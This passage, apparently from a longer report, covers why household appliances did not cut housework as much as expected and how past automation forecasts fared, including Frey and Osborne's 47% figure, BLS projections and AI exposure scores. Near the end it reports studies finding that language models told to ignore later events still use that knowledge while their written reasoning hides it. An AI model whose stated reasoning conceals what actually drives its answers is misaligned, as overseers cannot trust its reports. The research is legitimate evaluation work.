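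Yet Vanek found that full-time housewives in the 1960s spent more time on laundry than those of the 1920s. She thought this was because people owned more clothes and washed them more often. By Mrs Verett's figures, a family would have had to wash and iron 3.5 times as much to cancel out the time saved completely. The same arithmetic applies to the weavers, with cloth in place of clean clothes and price in place of the housewife's time.

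Cowan pointed to another cause. In the early twentieth century many households, and not only rich ones, paid a laundress or sent some of the wash to a commercial laundry. The electric washing machine brought that work back into the home. If a family had paid a laundress for all 8.5 hours of Mrs Verett's load, the housewife could do it herself in 2.4 hours with a full set of machines. The human labour in the load would fall by 71%, but the housewife's own laundry time would rise from nothing to 2.4 hours. Her diary would show more housework and the census would show that the laundress had lost her job, so a reader of either record alone would misunderstand the machine's effect.

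The large fall in laundry time came after 1965, when most homes already had a washing machine. Mrs Verett's results suggest a reason for the delay: after electrification, ironing made up nearly three-quarters of her remaining work. Better washing machines couldn't reduce ironing, but dryers and no-iron fabrics could. Families were also getting smaller, and more women had jobs. The diaries can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

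Laundry time has hardly changed since 1995. In 2025 women did some laundry on about 1.7 days a week, for a little over an hour each time, and men on about 0.6 days. Americans aged 15 and over averaged 1.2 hours of laundry a week. For that to be a 90% fall, they would once have had to average 12 hours, which is far more than any diary suggests. Scrubbing clothes on a board has very probably been eliminated, but the current survey can't confirm it because it uses the same code for washing by hand and loading a machine.

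### Shopping and childcare

According to Vanek, women spent less than two hours a week on shopping in the 1920s, but by the 1960s they spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops. Cowan attributes the increase to the car. Grocers, butchers and other tradesmen had delivered to the door, and even doctors had visited patients at home, but once families had cars, housewives did the driving. Housework grew because housewives took over work that delivery men had been paid to do, just as customers took on unpaid work when they began to photograph their own cheques.

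Time spent shopping has probably fallen since then. In 2025 women spent 5.4 hours a week and men 4.3 hours buying goods and services, including travel time. Less than an hour of that went to buying groceries. The figures include online purchases, and also time at the doctor's or the hairdresser's, which Vanek may have treated differently.

Childcare is harder to classify. Garey and Valerie Ramey reported in *The Rug Rat Race* (2010) that the time American parents spent on it declined for three decades, then rose sharply from the mid-1990s. The increase was about twice as large among college-educated parents. In 2025 women living with a child under six spent nearly 20 hours a week on childcare as their main activity, and men about 12. The rise is much smaller when averaged over the whole population, because fewer adults now have young children at home. In 2025 the average for everyone aged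 15 and over was 2.5 hours a week.

The main-activity rule could also explain some of the rise. Adults living with children under 13 had at least one of them in their care for another 36 hours a week while doing something else. A mother in 1925 who scrubbed clothes with her children beside her would have been counted as doing laundry. If a machine had done the scrubbing while she played with them, a diary would have shown less laundry and more childcare, though she was looking after them either way.

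### What reduced women's hours

Appliances are the obvious explanation, and Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu modeled it formally. Each household in their model decides when to buy appliances, whose price keeps falling, and whether the wife takes a paid job. Given the historical decline in appliance prices and the narrowing of the pay gap between men and women, the model produces a rise of 51 percentage points in the share of women in paid work, close to the actual rise. Cheaper appliances alone account for 28 of those points and the narrower pay gap alone for 10. The other 13 come from the two together, because better pay draws few women into jobs while housework fills their day.

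The result depends on an assumption that Vanek and Cowan would dispute. In the main version of the model, housework takes a fixed amount of time, and buying the equipment cuts it by a fixed proportion, so a household with a new washing machine can't choose to wash more often. Greenwood and colleagues relax this in another version, where households can vary both their equipment and their hours, and appliances still account for slightly more than half the rise. But the model assumes that appliances save time and doesn't test whether they did.

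Their historical evidence for the saving is also weak, because it relies on a doubtful figure for 1900. They cite the economist Stanley Lebergott's estimate that the average household spent 58 hours a week on meals, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 hours in 1975. The 1975 figure is believable. A footnote gives survey figures for 1976 of 20 hours for working wives and 34 for other wives, and if such surveys run about 50% too high, as in the comparison by Bianchi and colleagues, the true figures would be about 13 and 23. But the homemakers of the 1920s averaged only 51 hours on all their homemaking, including sewing, shopping and children, and Ramey's estimates show a fall of just six hours between 1900 and 1965. If Lebergott's 1900 figure is too high, appliances had less time to save than the model implies.

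A direct test would compare households that own an appliance with similar ones that don't. Michael Bittman, James Mahmud Rice and Judy Wajcman did this in *Appliances and Their Impact* (2004), using a 1997 Australian survey that was unusual in collecting both diaries and a list of the appliances in each home. Owning an appliance rarely went with less unpaid work for women, and sometimes went with more.

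The Australian study, which used data from 1997, is evidence against the idea that a new appliance frees up a fixed number of hours. It is weaker evidence about the washing machine or the water pipe, because few Australian homes lacked either by then, and the study could only compare owners and non-owners of newer appliances such as dishwashers, dryers and microwaves. People with a lot of washing are also more likely to buy a dryer, so owners might have spent even more time on laundry without one. A study that followed the same families before and after they bought an appliance would deal with much of this problem.

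Bianchi and colleagues estimated that about half of the 12-hour fall in women's weekly housework between 1965 and 1995 came from changes in women's circumstances, chiefly that more had jobs, fewer were married and they had fewer children. The other half occurred among women in similar circumstances, including those without jobs, and may reflect easy-care clothes, prepared food, more help from husbands and lower standards of cleanliness.

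This kind of accounting can't settle the dispute, because women's employment could be either an effect or a cause of owning appliances. Appliances may have made it possible for women to take jobs, in which case part of the half that Bianchi and colleagues attribute to women's circumstances is really an effect of appliances. Or higher pay may have drawn women into jobs, and the second income then paid for the dishwasher, making appliances partly a result of employment. Women's pay rose only from about 50% to about 60% of men's between 1890 and 1970, which Greenwood and colleagues take as evidence against wages as the main cause. But women's real earnings grew fivefold over the period, so an hour spent sewing a dress meant giving up far more pay, which could have ended home sewing even without new household machines.

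The most defensible reading is that pipes, central heating and electricity greatly reduced the labour in each chore, and that families used much of the saving to have cleaner clothes and larger houses until women had better uses for the time. The appliances made shorter hours possible, but they don't explain why full-time housewives' hours stayed the same for so long.

### Paid work, and AI at home

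Diaries would have recorded the spread of typing from typists to everyone else, at least when people typed at home, but they record paid work poorly. The American survey groups all the tasks of a person's job under "working", whether the person is a surgeon or a typist, so a machine could transform every job in the country without changing the diary tables. A forecaster needs the census to track paid work, such as a laundress's, as well as diaries to track unpaid housework.

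In *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, the sociologist Daminger revisited the argument over whether modern appliances save time, prompted by recent speculation about AI, and noted that academics still disagree. The 2025 diaries give a rough upper limit on the time that current chatbots could save directly. Household management, which covers bills, paperwork and planning, took 1.2 hours a week per person, and personal messages and helping children with homework added about half an hour. Cooking, washing up, cleaning and laundry took 8.5 hours, but software without a body can do little of that work.

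The most time AI could save is less than the household management total, since that category also includes wrapping presents and carrying in the groceries. Even a large change within the category could be hard to see. The current code list uses the same code for making a shopping list with or without Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, so the tables would show any minutes saved but not which tool saved them.

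## How past forecasts of automation turned out

Several of the best-known predictions about automation are now old enough to check. A forecaster may predict that an activity will be eliminated, that the number of people doing it will change, or only that a machine could do it. Readers have often taken a claim that a machine could do a job to mean that the job would disappear.

### Seventy labels and the figure of 47%

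The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within perhaps a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in O\*NET. They and a group of machine-learning researchers picked 70 whose prospects they felt sure about. For each one, they asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks, given enough data. They answered yes for 37 and no for 33.

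Next they chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent the things machines did badly. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and handling. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. They used a statistical program to learn how the ratings differed between the 37 occupations and the 33, and to give each of the 702 occupations a probability of automation. The occupations that Frey and Osborne counted as high risk, with a probability of 0.7 or more, employed 47% of American workers in 2010.

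Telemarketers' score of 0.99 means that the same group of people would almost certainly have answered yes for an occupation with those ratings, not that telemarketing jobs had a 99% chance of disappearing. The method's only evidence about automation is the 70 original answers. In *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) objects that nobody checked those answers against real cases of automation and that the group had no devil's advocate. He finds it implausible that roofers, models and animal breeders came out as highly automatable.

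Some of the answers look wrong. Coelli and Borland (2019) point out in *Behind the headline number* that the group marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the listed tasks for those jobs include interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing. The phrase "given enough data" also left out a good deal of work, since workers gather much of that data themselves. Of the 13 managerial, professional and technical occupations that the group marked as automatable, 12 rate average or higher on gathering information.

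Coelli and Borland also found that Frey and Osborne's results contradict the theory behind them. Frey and Osborne treated manual dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet occupations that need more of it tended to receive higher probabilities of automation. The headline share of jobs at high risk also depends heavily on the cut-off. By Coelli and Borland's count, it is 64% at a cut-off of 0.5, 48% at 0.7 and 31% at 0.9, and nothing in the method favours one cut-off over another.

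### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Bessen noted that by October 2016, machines had not completely taken over any of the 37 occupations marked as fully automatable. He thought that either the labels were wrong or there were large economic or technical obstacles to automation. Three years is a short time to test a prediction about a decade or two, but the labels were based on what the equipment of 2013 could do, not on future inventions.

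Coelli and Borland ran a wider test on 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Because many things besides technology affect employment, they tested only whether the predicted probabilities of automation helped to explain which occupations grew faster. Employment in the high-risk occupations as a group grew by about 7%, compared with 11% in the rest. Moving from a probability of 0 to 1 was associated with about 6.6 percentage points less growth.

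Most of that link disappeared once the analysis accounted for the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. The difference shrank to 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so it could easily be zero. Economists had been saying since 2003 that computers replace routine work, and a forecaster who relied on that idea alone would have done about as well.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) is a later check that runs to 2024. It matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to 70 occupations with very high or very low scores for how much Microsoft's Copilot chatbot could help with the work. This is a different set from the 70 occupations that the Oxford group had labelled.

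| Frey and Osborne's probability | Occupations | Average change in jobs, 2019–24 | Steepest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | Telemarketers, −51% | Models, +131% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | Production workers' helpers, −45% | Personal financial advisers, +29% |
| Low (under 0.3) | 16 | +8% | Mathematicians, −16% | Prosthodontists, +55% |

The low-risk occupations did best, as the probabilities would suggest, but the high-risk ones did slightly better than the moderate ones. That difference depends on one occupation, models, because the averages weight every occupation equally, however few people work in it. Without models, the high-risk average would be about −6%, level with the moderate group. The choice of occupations and the pandemic in the middle of the period are also reasons not to rely on the exact numbers.

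No occupation in the table came near a 90% fall in those five years, but telemarketing may be approaching one over a longer period. According to a 2022 BLS study, the number of telemarketers fell 37% between 1999 and 2009 and, in a slightly different series, 60% between 2008 and 2019. With the later fall of 51%, the total drop since 1999 is roughly 85%, and nearer 90% relative to population. BLS research attributed the fall up to 2018 mostly to do-not-call registers and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls, and attributed little of it to automation, so the drop is weaker support for the forecast probability of 0.99 than it appears.

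Frey and Osborne made the opposite error with writers, underestimating how capable the technology would become. They thought that occupations needing a lot of creativity or social intelligence were unlikely to be automated within a decade or two, and they gave writers and authors a 0.038 probability of automation. Chatbots that produce fluent text arrived within ten years. Broady and colleagues argue that the technology has since narrowed or removed all the obstacles that Frey and Osborne relied on. Yet the number of writers and authors rose 4% between 2019 and 2024, so the forecast was right about jobs at least until then.

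### The official projections

BLS has projected employment by occupation since the 1960s, usually ten years ahead. According to Handel, staff first project total employment in each industry, assuming full employment. They then apply each occupation's current share of that industry's workforce, changing the share only where research gives them a reason. The change is around 10% for a large occupation with an established trend and 20% to 30% for others. They can make a 50% change, but only after careful consideration.

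Staff also wait until firms have begun to adopt a technology before counting it, so a machine that exists only in a laboratory doesn't affect the projection. This method can forecast change but hardly ever elimination. Even if staff halved an occupation's share of jobs in its industries in every ten-year round, and those industries stayed the same size, the occupation would take more than thirty years to shrink by 90%.

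The 2022 BLS study looked at 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs at risk from robots and AI, such as truck drivers, fast-food workers, translators and loan officers. Together they had 31.2 million jobs in 2008. BLS had projected that these would grow by 7.8% by 2018, and they grew by 7.5%.

For individual occupations, though, some of the errors were huge:

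| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 occupations | +8% | +8% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Freight, stock and material movers | −1% | +28% |
| Surgeons | +17% | −30% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | +8% | −21% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |

The total was accurate because the errors cancelled out. Some of the errors may come from changes in how BLS classified jobs. BLS attributes most of the programmers' decline to offshoring, and thinks robots probably had nothing to do with the fall in surgeons. A programmer in 2008 could not have learned from the projections or the automation literature that two in five programming jobs would be gone in ten years. Trends can also reverse quickly. The number of translators grew by half while machine translation was improving fast and then, by Broady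 and colleagues' figures, fell 9% between 2019 and 2024.

BLS's own *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 reports that the agency correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups. For the decade to 2014, BLS reported 82% for occupations. These rates are less impressive than they sound because most occupations grow. Of the 22 major groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so a forecaster who predicted growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time.

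A harder test compares the BLS projections with the simple assumption that every occupation will keep its present share of total employment. Between 2014 and 2024, the projections were more accurate than this assumption for 475 detailed occupations and less accurate for 345, and their total error was 7% smaller. That is a small advantage for a large research staff, and it suggests that much of what happens to a single occupation over ten years can't be predicted from trends and known technologies.

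In 1999 Rosenthal, a BLS official, concluded in *The quality of BLS projections* that the bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. Handel rates the projections for 1988 to 2000 as very good and those for 1978 to 1990 as poor, and notes that the poor ones covered a period of rapid change. The projections are least reliable when occupations are changing fastest, which seriously limits their use for predicting the effects of AI.

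Handel finds that, over eight years, the official projections predicted changes in Frey and Osborne's three risk groups better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities did. He expects the high-risk group's share of jobs to fall by only 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030.

### Radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton forecast that the outlook for radiologists' jobs over the next five to ten years was quite negative, because AI was learning to read medical images. A paper in a leading radiology journal at about that time contained a stronger forecast, that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology". Both forecasts were for a specific occupation and period, so anyone can check them, unlike most predictions about automation.

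The specialty still exists ten years later. BLS reproduces American Medical Association counts of radiologists who mainly care for patients: 28,444 in 2000, 36,493 in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019, when the series ends. Their share of all doctors fell slightly, from 4.35% in 2016 to 4.26% in 2019. BLS describes a relative decline of this size as gradual, and it began before 2016. The Princeton talk summary's report of record hiring is more recent but gives no headcount.

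Hinton misjudged the occupation more than the technology. By 2022 BLS could cite many papers in which software read images as well as radiologists or better. But radiologists have other tasks too, and the demand for their work depends on the age of the population and on how insurers pay for scans. The headcounts show that the occupation survived, but not how many hours radiologists now spend looking at images. Reading scans could be shrinking as an activity while the number of radiologists grows.

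### How exposure scores work

Since 2023, most forecasts about generative AI have started from exposure scores. The most widely used scores come from an OpenAI-led study by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), human raters and GPT-4 judged each O\*NET task and counted it as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality.

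The rubric separates tasks that a chatbot could speed up on its own from tasks that would need additional software built around it. The most common version of the score, called beta, gives tasks of the second kind half weight. An occupation with ten tasks, three that a chatbot alone could speed up and four that would need extra software, scores (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.5. By this measure, about 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

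A high score is weak evidence that AI will eliminate an activity, because the rubric gives the same score to a task that a person can now do in half the time and a task that no longer needs a person. If AI exactly halved the time for every task in an occupation, the occupation would get the highest possible score, but under the formula for partial automation, its employment could fall by at most half.

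*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) shows that the exposure score also doesn't measure what workers do with AI, and measures of actual use often differ from it. A Brookings Institution review notes that several clerical and office occupations rank high on exposure but low on use. Those workers may be about to be affected, or the raters may have misjudged their jobs, and the scores alone don't show which.

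### When the rater changes

Exposure scores depend heavily on which model does the rating. Yin and co-authors (2026) applied Eloundou's rubric to the same O\*NET tasks with three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Lund and colleagues see this partly as a sign that the rubric was tuned to GPT-4. Progress in AI can't be the main explanation, since the three models are of similar age, and it seems more likely that they applied the same instructions differently.

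Yin and co-authors found that the models' scores differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work, and were more consistent for purely physical or purely written work. The scores are therefore least reliable for jobs whose tasks are hard to separate, which may be the jobs where a forecast would be most useful.

Exposure scores are more reliable for ranking occupations than for measuring how exposed each one is. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compared several language models' ratings of British jobs. When the same model was run again with the same instructions, a single rating reproduced the ranking with a reliability of 0.96 for one model and 0.89 for another, where 1 is perfect. Changing the wording of the instructions lowered the figure only to about 0.85. But the share of British jobs with exposure above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending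 on the rater. A claim that a third of jobs are exposed is therefore much less trustworthy than a claim that bookkeepers are more exposed than plumbers.

### Whether the scores predict anything

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) tested how well exposure scores predicted unemployment. Lund and colleagues report that the scores agreed only weakly with one another, and some were negatively correlated. No single score predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination, which included Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Eloundou's scores, explained about 30% of the variation in risk between occupations. After accounting for workers' education, skills and region, the combination explained a further 18 percentage points.

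This is the best evidence that exposure scores hold some information about what happens to workers. But a weighted combination of scores has more freedom to fit the data than any single score, so part of its advantage would appear even if the scores were poor. Predicting unemployment in later years would be a stronger test. Unemployment is also a different outcome from elimination. Unemployment data might have missed the loss of telephone operators' jobs, because young women's employment hardly changed when cities switched to dial.

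Tomei and Klein Teeselink have tried to measure something closer to automation. They ask how easily developers could train an AI system to do a task alone through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying a task repeatedly and receiving a score. Reinforcement learning suits tasks whose results a computer can check and whose settings it can simulate. They give a score of zero to the 44% of tasks that require a body. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest. Power plant operators rank much higher than on Eloundou's measure, and musicians and chief executives rank much lower.

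Three newer models gave very similar rankings on this index, with correlations of about 0.97 across occupations. Some of that agreement arises because the models nearly always agreed on which tasks need a body, and those tasks all score zero. The index is too new to test against events. It also leaves out robots, so the job of dishwasher scores zero however good dishwashing robots become.

### Patents since 1850

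All these scores describe recent technology, so it is hard to know from them whether exposure has mattered much for jobs in the long run. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that also covers earlier machines.

They had a language model with web search describe the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. They turned these descriptions and the text of patents into embeddings, as Autor and Thompson had done with task statements. A task counted as exposed if its embedding was close to those of patents from the same period. They compared each occupation's exposure with its later growth in employment.

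Occupations with higher average exposure grew more slowly afterwards, but the effect was weaker if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. For example, two occupations might each have five tasks and the same average exposure. In one, new machines help a little with every task. In the other, they take over one task almost completely and do not affect the rest. The model predicts that the second occupation will do better, because its workers can move their time to the other four tasks.

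These results held broadly across the period, except from 1880 to 1920, when the census was changing its definitions of occupations. To separate cause from coincidence, the researchers used breakthroughs in one field that later led to labour-saving inventions in another, such as advances in information storage that led to better computers. Exposure of manual tasks went with job losses throughout. Exposure of mental tasks went with job gains until about the 1960s and with losses afterwards, while exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no clear link to employment.

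The reversal for mental tasks shows the risk of extrapolating from past trends. In 1960, a forecaster who knew the whole record would have expected office machines to create office jobs, just before that pattern reversed. The measure of exposure may also be flawed. The language model that described the tasks of 1900 learned from modern texts, which include many accounts of which trades died and why. If it described those trades in terms of the machines that replaced them, the link between exposure and decline would look stronger than a forecaster at the time could have found.

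Schmidt and colleagues use their model to predict that AI will reverse the pattern of the twentieth century and raise demand for occupations with lower pay, less education and fewer women. They assume that AI mainly takes over mental tasks that need little experience. They predict which occupations will grow relative to others, but not which will disappear.

### Whether exposure was meant as a forecast

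The methods differ both in what they estimate and in whether they set a date:

| Method | What it estimates | Period | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whether experts would call an occupation fully automatable | Perhaps a decade or two | Technical possibility |
| BLS projections | Number of jobs | Ten years | Change |
| Hinton on radiologists | Loss of jobs in one occupation | Five to ten years | Close to elimination |
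| Eloundou's scores | Share of tasks that AI could make at least twice as fast | None | Technical possibility, including augmentation |
| Frank's combined score | Risk of unemployment | Years in the data | Change |
| Tomei and Klein Teeselink | How easily AI could learn to do the tasks alone | None | Technical possibility |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Employment growth compared with other occupations | Decades | Change |

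Defenders of exposure measures say critics test them as forecasts, which they were never meant to be. In support of this, the published version of Frey and Osborne's study includes the sentence "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated" (quoted in Coelli and Borland). Eloundou and co-authors warned that occupations may not divide neatly into tasks, and that their analysis would largely fail if they don't. Lund and colleagues call the scores signals, not forecasts, and blame later users for dropping the original warnings.

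The reply that these studies weren't predictions is fair for Eloundou and co-authors, whose rubric measures time saved. It works less well for Frey and Osborne. They wrote that high-probability occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon" and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Seven years after the first version, Frey told the New Statesman that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", so it should be checked against what happened.

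A measure of technical possibility is still useful if it's accurate, because a machine can't take over a task that it can't do. Firms or researchers could also check its accuracy without waiting for employment to change. In 2013, for example, the Oxford group thought a computer could do all of an accountant's tasks. Trying this would show whether the raters were right before anyone used their ratings to predict jobs.

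According to Tomei and Klein Teeselink, a forecast of employment would need to include the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can learn, whether the wages saved would cover the cost of the training, and how much more customers would buy at a lower price. Their index estimates only part of the first, and none of the exposure scores measures the other two.

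## Testing elimination forecasts on historical data

An activity can take half a century to disappear, so testing a forecasting method on the past is faster than waiting to see whether its forecasts come true. In this kind of test, called a backtest, forecasters apply the method using only what people knew at the time and see whether it identifies the activities that later vanished. Backtests are easy to do badly because knowledge of the outcome can influence every step.

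### A fair test, step by step

Suppose the test covers American occupations from 1950.

1. Fix the start date, the end date and the list of occupations, for example the 271 in the 1950 census, followed to 2010.
2. Use only information that existed in 1950, such as earlier censuses, patents and trade papers. O\*NET's task descriptions are off limits because analysts wrote them decades later.
3. Define the outcome before looking at it, for example a fall of at least 90% from the peak in the occupation's share of all workers.
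4. Write down what simple rules would predict. One rule is that nothing disappears, and another is that past trends continue.
5. Score the method and the simple rules in the same way.

The end date of a historical test can change its result. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 420,000 telephone operators in 1970, more than in any earlier census, so they would count as survivors in a test ending that year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* lists 3,500 telephone operators and 35,400 switchboard operators in 2025. Their combined share of all workers was about 96% below the 1970 level, although the 1970 and 2025 counts come from different series.

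Forecasts that simply extend past trends are harder to beat than they look. The number of boardinghouse keepers fell from 165,000 in 1910 to 30,000 in 1950. At the same rate of decline, about 13,000 would have remained in 1970, few enough to count as eliminated, and the actual number was 7,000. A method therefore deserves little credit for predicting the elimination of an occupation that was already declining steeply. If AI-exposed jobs were also in decline before chatbots spread, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) indicates, a forecast of their further decline has to be more accurate than one that extends that trend.

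A trend rule fails when the direction changes. The number of elevator operators grew by about 11% in the 1940s. Two more decades of that growth would have produced about 121,000 in 1970, but there were 37,000. For telephone operators, the rule would have given a forecast that was too low. Their number fell by 14% in the 1930s, from 249,000 to 214,000 in the census series, and the same rate of decline each decade would have left about 136,000 in 1970, less than a third of the real figure. A better method could outperform the trend rule at turning points like these.

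### How many false alarms to expect

A method that is usually right can still be nearly useless if the outcome is rare. Suppose a method catches 80% of the occupations that vanish and wrongly flags 10% of those that survive. Its usefulness among the 271 occupations depends on how many vanished. That number is 1 if we count only occupations lost mainly to automation, as in Bessen's comparison, and 38 if we count losses from all causes and the press figures are right.

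| | 1 vanished | 38 vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Vanished occupations flagged | 0.8 on average | 30 |
| Survivors flagged by mistake | 27 | 23 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 3% | 57% |
| Occupations the method classifies correctly | 90% | 89% |
| Occupations classified correctly by assuming that nothing disappears | 99.6% | 86% |

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how "vanished" is defined, even though the method is equally good under each definition. If only one of the 271 occupations counts as vanished, about 97% of the alarms are false, so a worker whose job was flagged has little reason to worry. If 38 count as vanished, a flagged job is more likely than not to disappear. At least half the alarms are correct only if about 30 or more occupations vanish.

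The method would look even better if tested on job titles. At the yearly turnover that Althobaiti and colleagues measured, half of any 1,000 titles would be gone in 30 years, and the method would produce 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones. But part of that success would come from predicting editors' decisions.

Counting right and wrong answers also ignores how confident a forecaster was. The Brier score accounts for confidence by averaging the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an occupation a 10% chance of vanishing scores 0.81 on that forecast if it vanishes and 0.01 if it survives.

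In the case with 38 disappearances, a forecaster who knew only the base rate and gave every occupation a 14% chance would score 0.121. A forecaster who used the method's alarms, giving flagged occupations a 57% chance and the others 3.5%, would lower the score to 0.076. With a single disappearance, the scores are 0.0037 and 0.0036, so the alarms add almost nothing. A test with one disappearance also couldn't show that the method catches 80% of disappearances, since it would either catch that one or miss it.

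### Five warning signs

Evidence on activities that have disappeared suggests several features a forecaster might look for. The job may consist of so few tasks that one machine can do nearly all of it. The task may only link two parts of a system, as when an operator connects two callers. Customers may be able to do the task themselves. A different process may give people what they want without the task. People may not want much more of the product when it gets cheaper.

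The table applies these signs to eight familiar cases. The ratings are this report's own illustration, made with the outcomes already known, and another rater could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Activity | Narrow bundle | Only a link | Customer can do it | Rival process | Flat demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Eliminated |
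| Telephone operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Eliminated, after decades |
| Typist | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Job nearly gone, typing widespread |
| Bank teller | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Down 44% from 2006 to 2025 |
| Cashier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 3.3 million jobs in 2023 |
| Paralegal | No | No | No | No | No | Grew from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s |
| Home sewing | No | No | No | Yes | No | Nearly gone from American homes |
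| Laundry | No | No | No | No | No | Still 1.2 hours a week per person |

Cashiers are the worst failure for the signs of elimination, because the job shows all of them and is still one of the country's largest occupations. Barcode scanners cut checkout times by 18% to 19%, according to figures that Bessen cites, yet the number of cashiers grew after shops adopted them. NewsNation reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a loss of 353,100 cashier jobs, or 10.6%, between 2023 and 2033, which is far short of elimination. Someone who trusts the signs could still say that cashiers will disappear later, and nobody can disprove that forecast unless it includes a date.

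Whether a bundle counts as narrow also depends on how one describes the work. A rater in 1920 who counted telephone operators' billing and directory work might have called their job broad. Home sewing shrank even though it was broad by any description.

It can be hard to tell whether a task is only a link between people and what they want. In 1980, bank tellers seemed to be only a link between customers and their accounts, but Fortune describes branches as moving from processing transactions to managing customer relationships. Banks hired more loan officers, personal bankers and fraud specialists as they expanded. Even correctly identifying a task as a link doesn't predict when it will be eliminated, as the long survival of telephone operators shows.

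Knowing that customers could take over a task is a poor guide to timing too, as elevators show. It can also predict the wrong outcome. Typing had spread by 2025, even though only 40,400 typists' jobs were left.

Three of the four jobs or chores that have nearly disappeared had no rival process. Bank tellers did have one, but no forecaster in 1975 could have listed a banking app as a rival to a bank branch. A rating based on 1975 information would give tellers two signs instead of three.

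Flat demand is the least useful of the five predictors. Among the activities that nearly vanished, only elevator operating faced flat demand. Demand affects the number of jobs only while people still do part of the work.

Suppose a forecaster predicted that any activity with at least three signs would disappear. The rule would correctly flag elevator operators, telephone operators and typists, wrongly flag tellers and cashiers, and miss home sewing. It would be right in five of the eight cases, while assuming that nothing disappears would be right in four. This comparison makes the signs look more reliable than they are, because half of these eight cases nearly vanished. Only one of the 271 census occupations had vanished, so if the rule wrongly flagged half of all survivors, as it does here, it would raise about 135 false alarms.

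### Judges who already know the outcome

The signs fit elevator operators well partly because they were drawn from that case. A fairer test would choose signs from trades that declined before 1950 and apply them, unchanged, to later ones. Raters should judge each trade from descriptions written at the time, such as the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which predates most office computers. But modern raters would still know what happened to typists, and that could bias their ratings.

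Hindsight can also enter through the data. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) checks an economic model against earlier waves of technology. Comparable data don't exist for the oldest waves, so the researchers assigned values based on what historians later concluded. They coded electrification as a case of broadly shared gains because the gains eventually became broad, which made the model almost certain to match history. The researchers describe the older cases as a check on the direction of the effect, not an estimate of it.

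Using language models as judges makes the problem worse, although they can rate hundreds of occupations in minutes. Like the model that Schmidt and colleagues used to describe the trades of 1900, they were trained on accounts that people wrote afterwards. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tries to measure the resulting bias.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't fully stop that knowledge from affecting its forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, and others resolved afterwards. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but 52% of the gap they showed without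 it remained. The instruction removed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, which Li and colleagues attribute to heavier news coverage of political events. If so, well-known cases of elimination, such as the loss of elevator operators' jobs, would be especially hard for a model to ignore.

The leak didn't show up in the models' written reasoning either. About 98% of the reasoning contained no reference to later events, and the models trained most heavily to reason made the fewest such references but had larger gaps.

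Part of the gap may come from legitimate knowledge of recent events. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models only on questions about events after their training text ended. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 on a scale based on the Brier score, because models have more information about the months near the end of their training text. The gaps that Li and colleagues found under the instruction averaged between 0.064 and 0.097, depending on the type of model and prompt, so recent knowledge could account for a good part of them. However, the two studies used different questions, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other.

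Zhang and Stadie also show why a small leak does so much damage. In their model, a leak moves the forecast part of the way from an honest probability *h* towards the true outcome *y*:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × h + w × y

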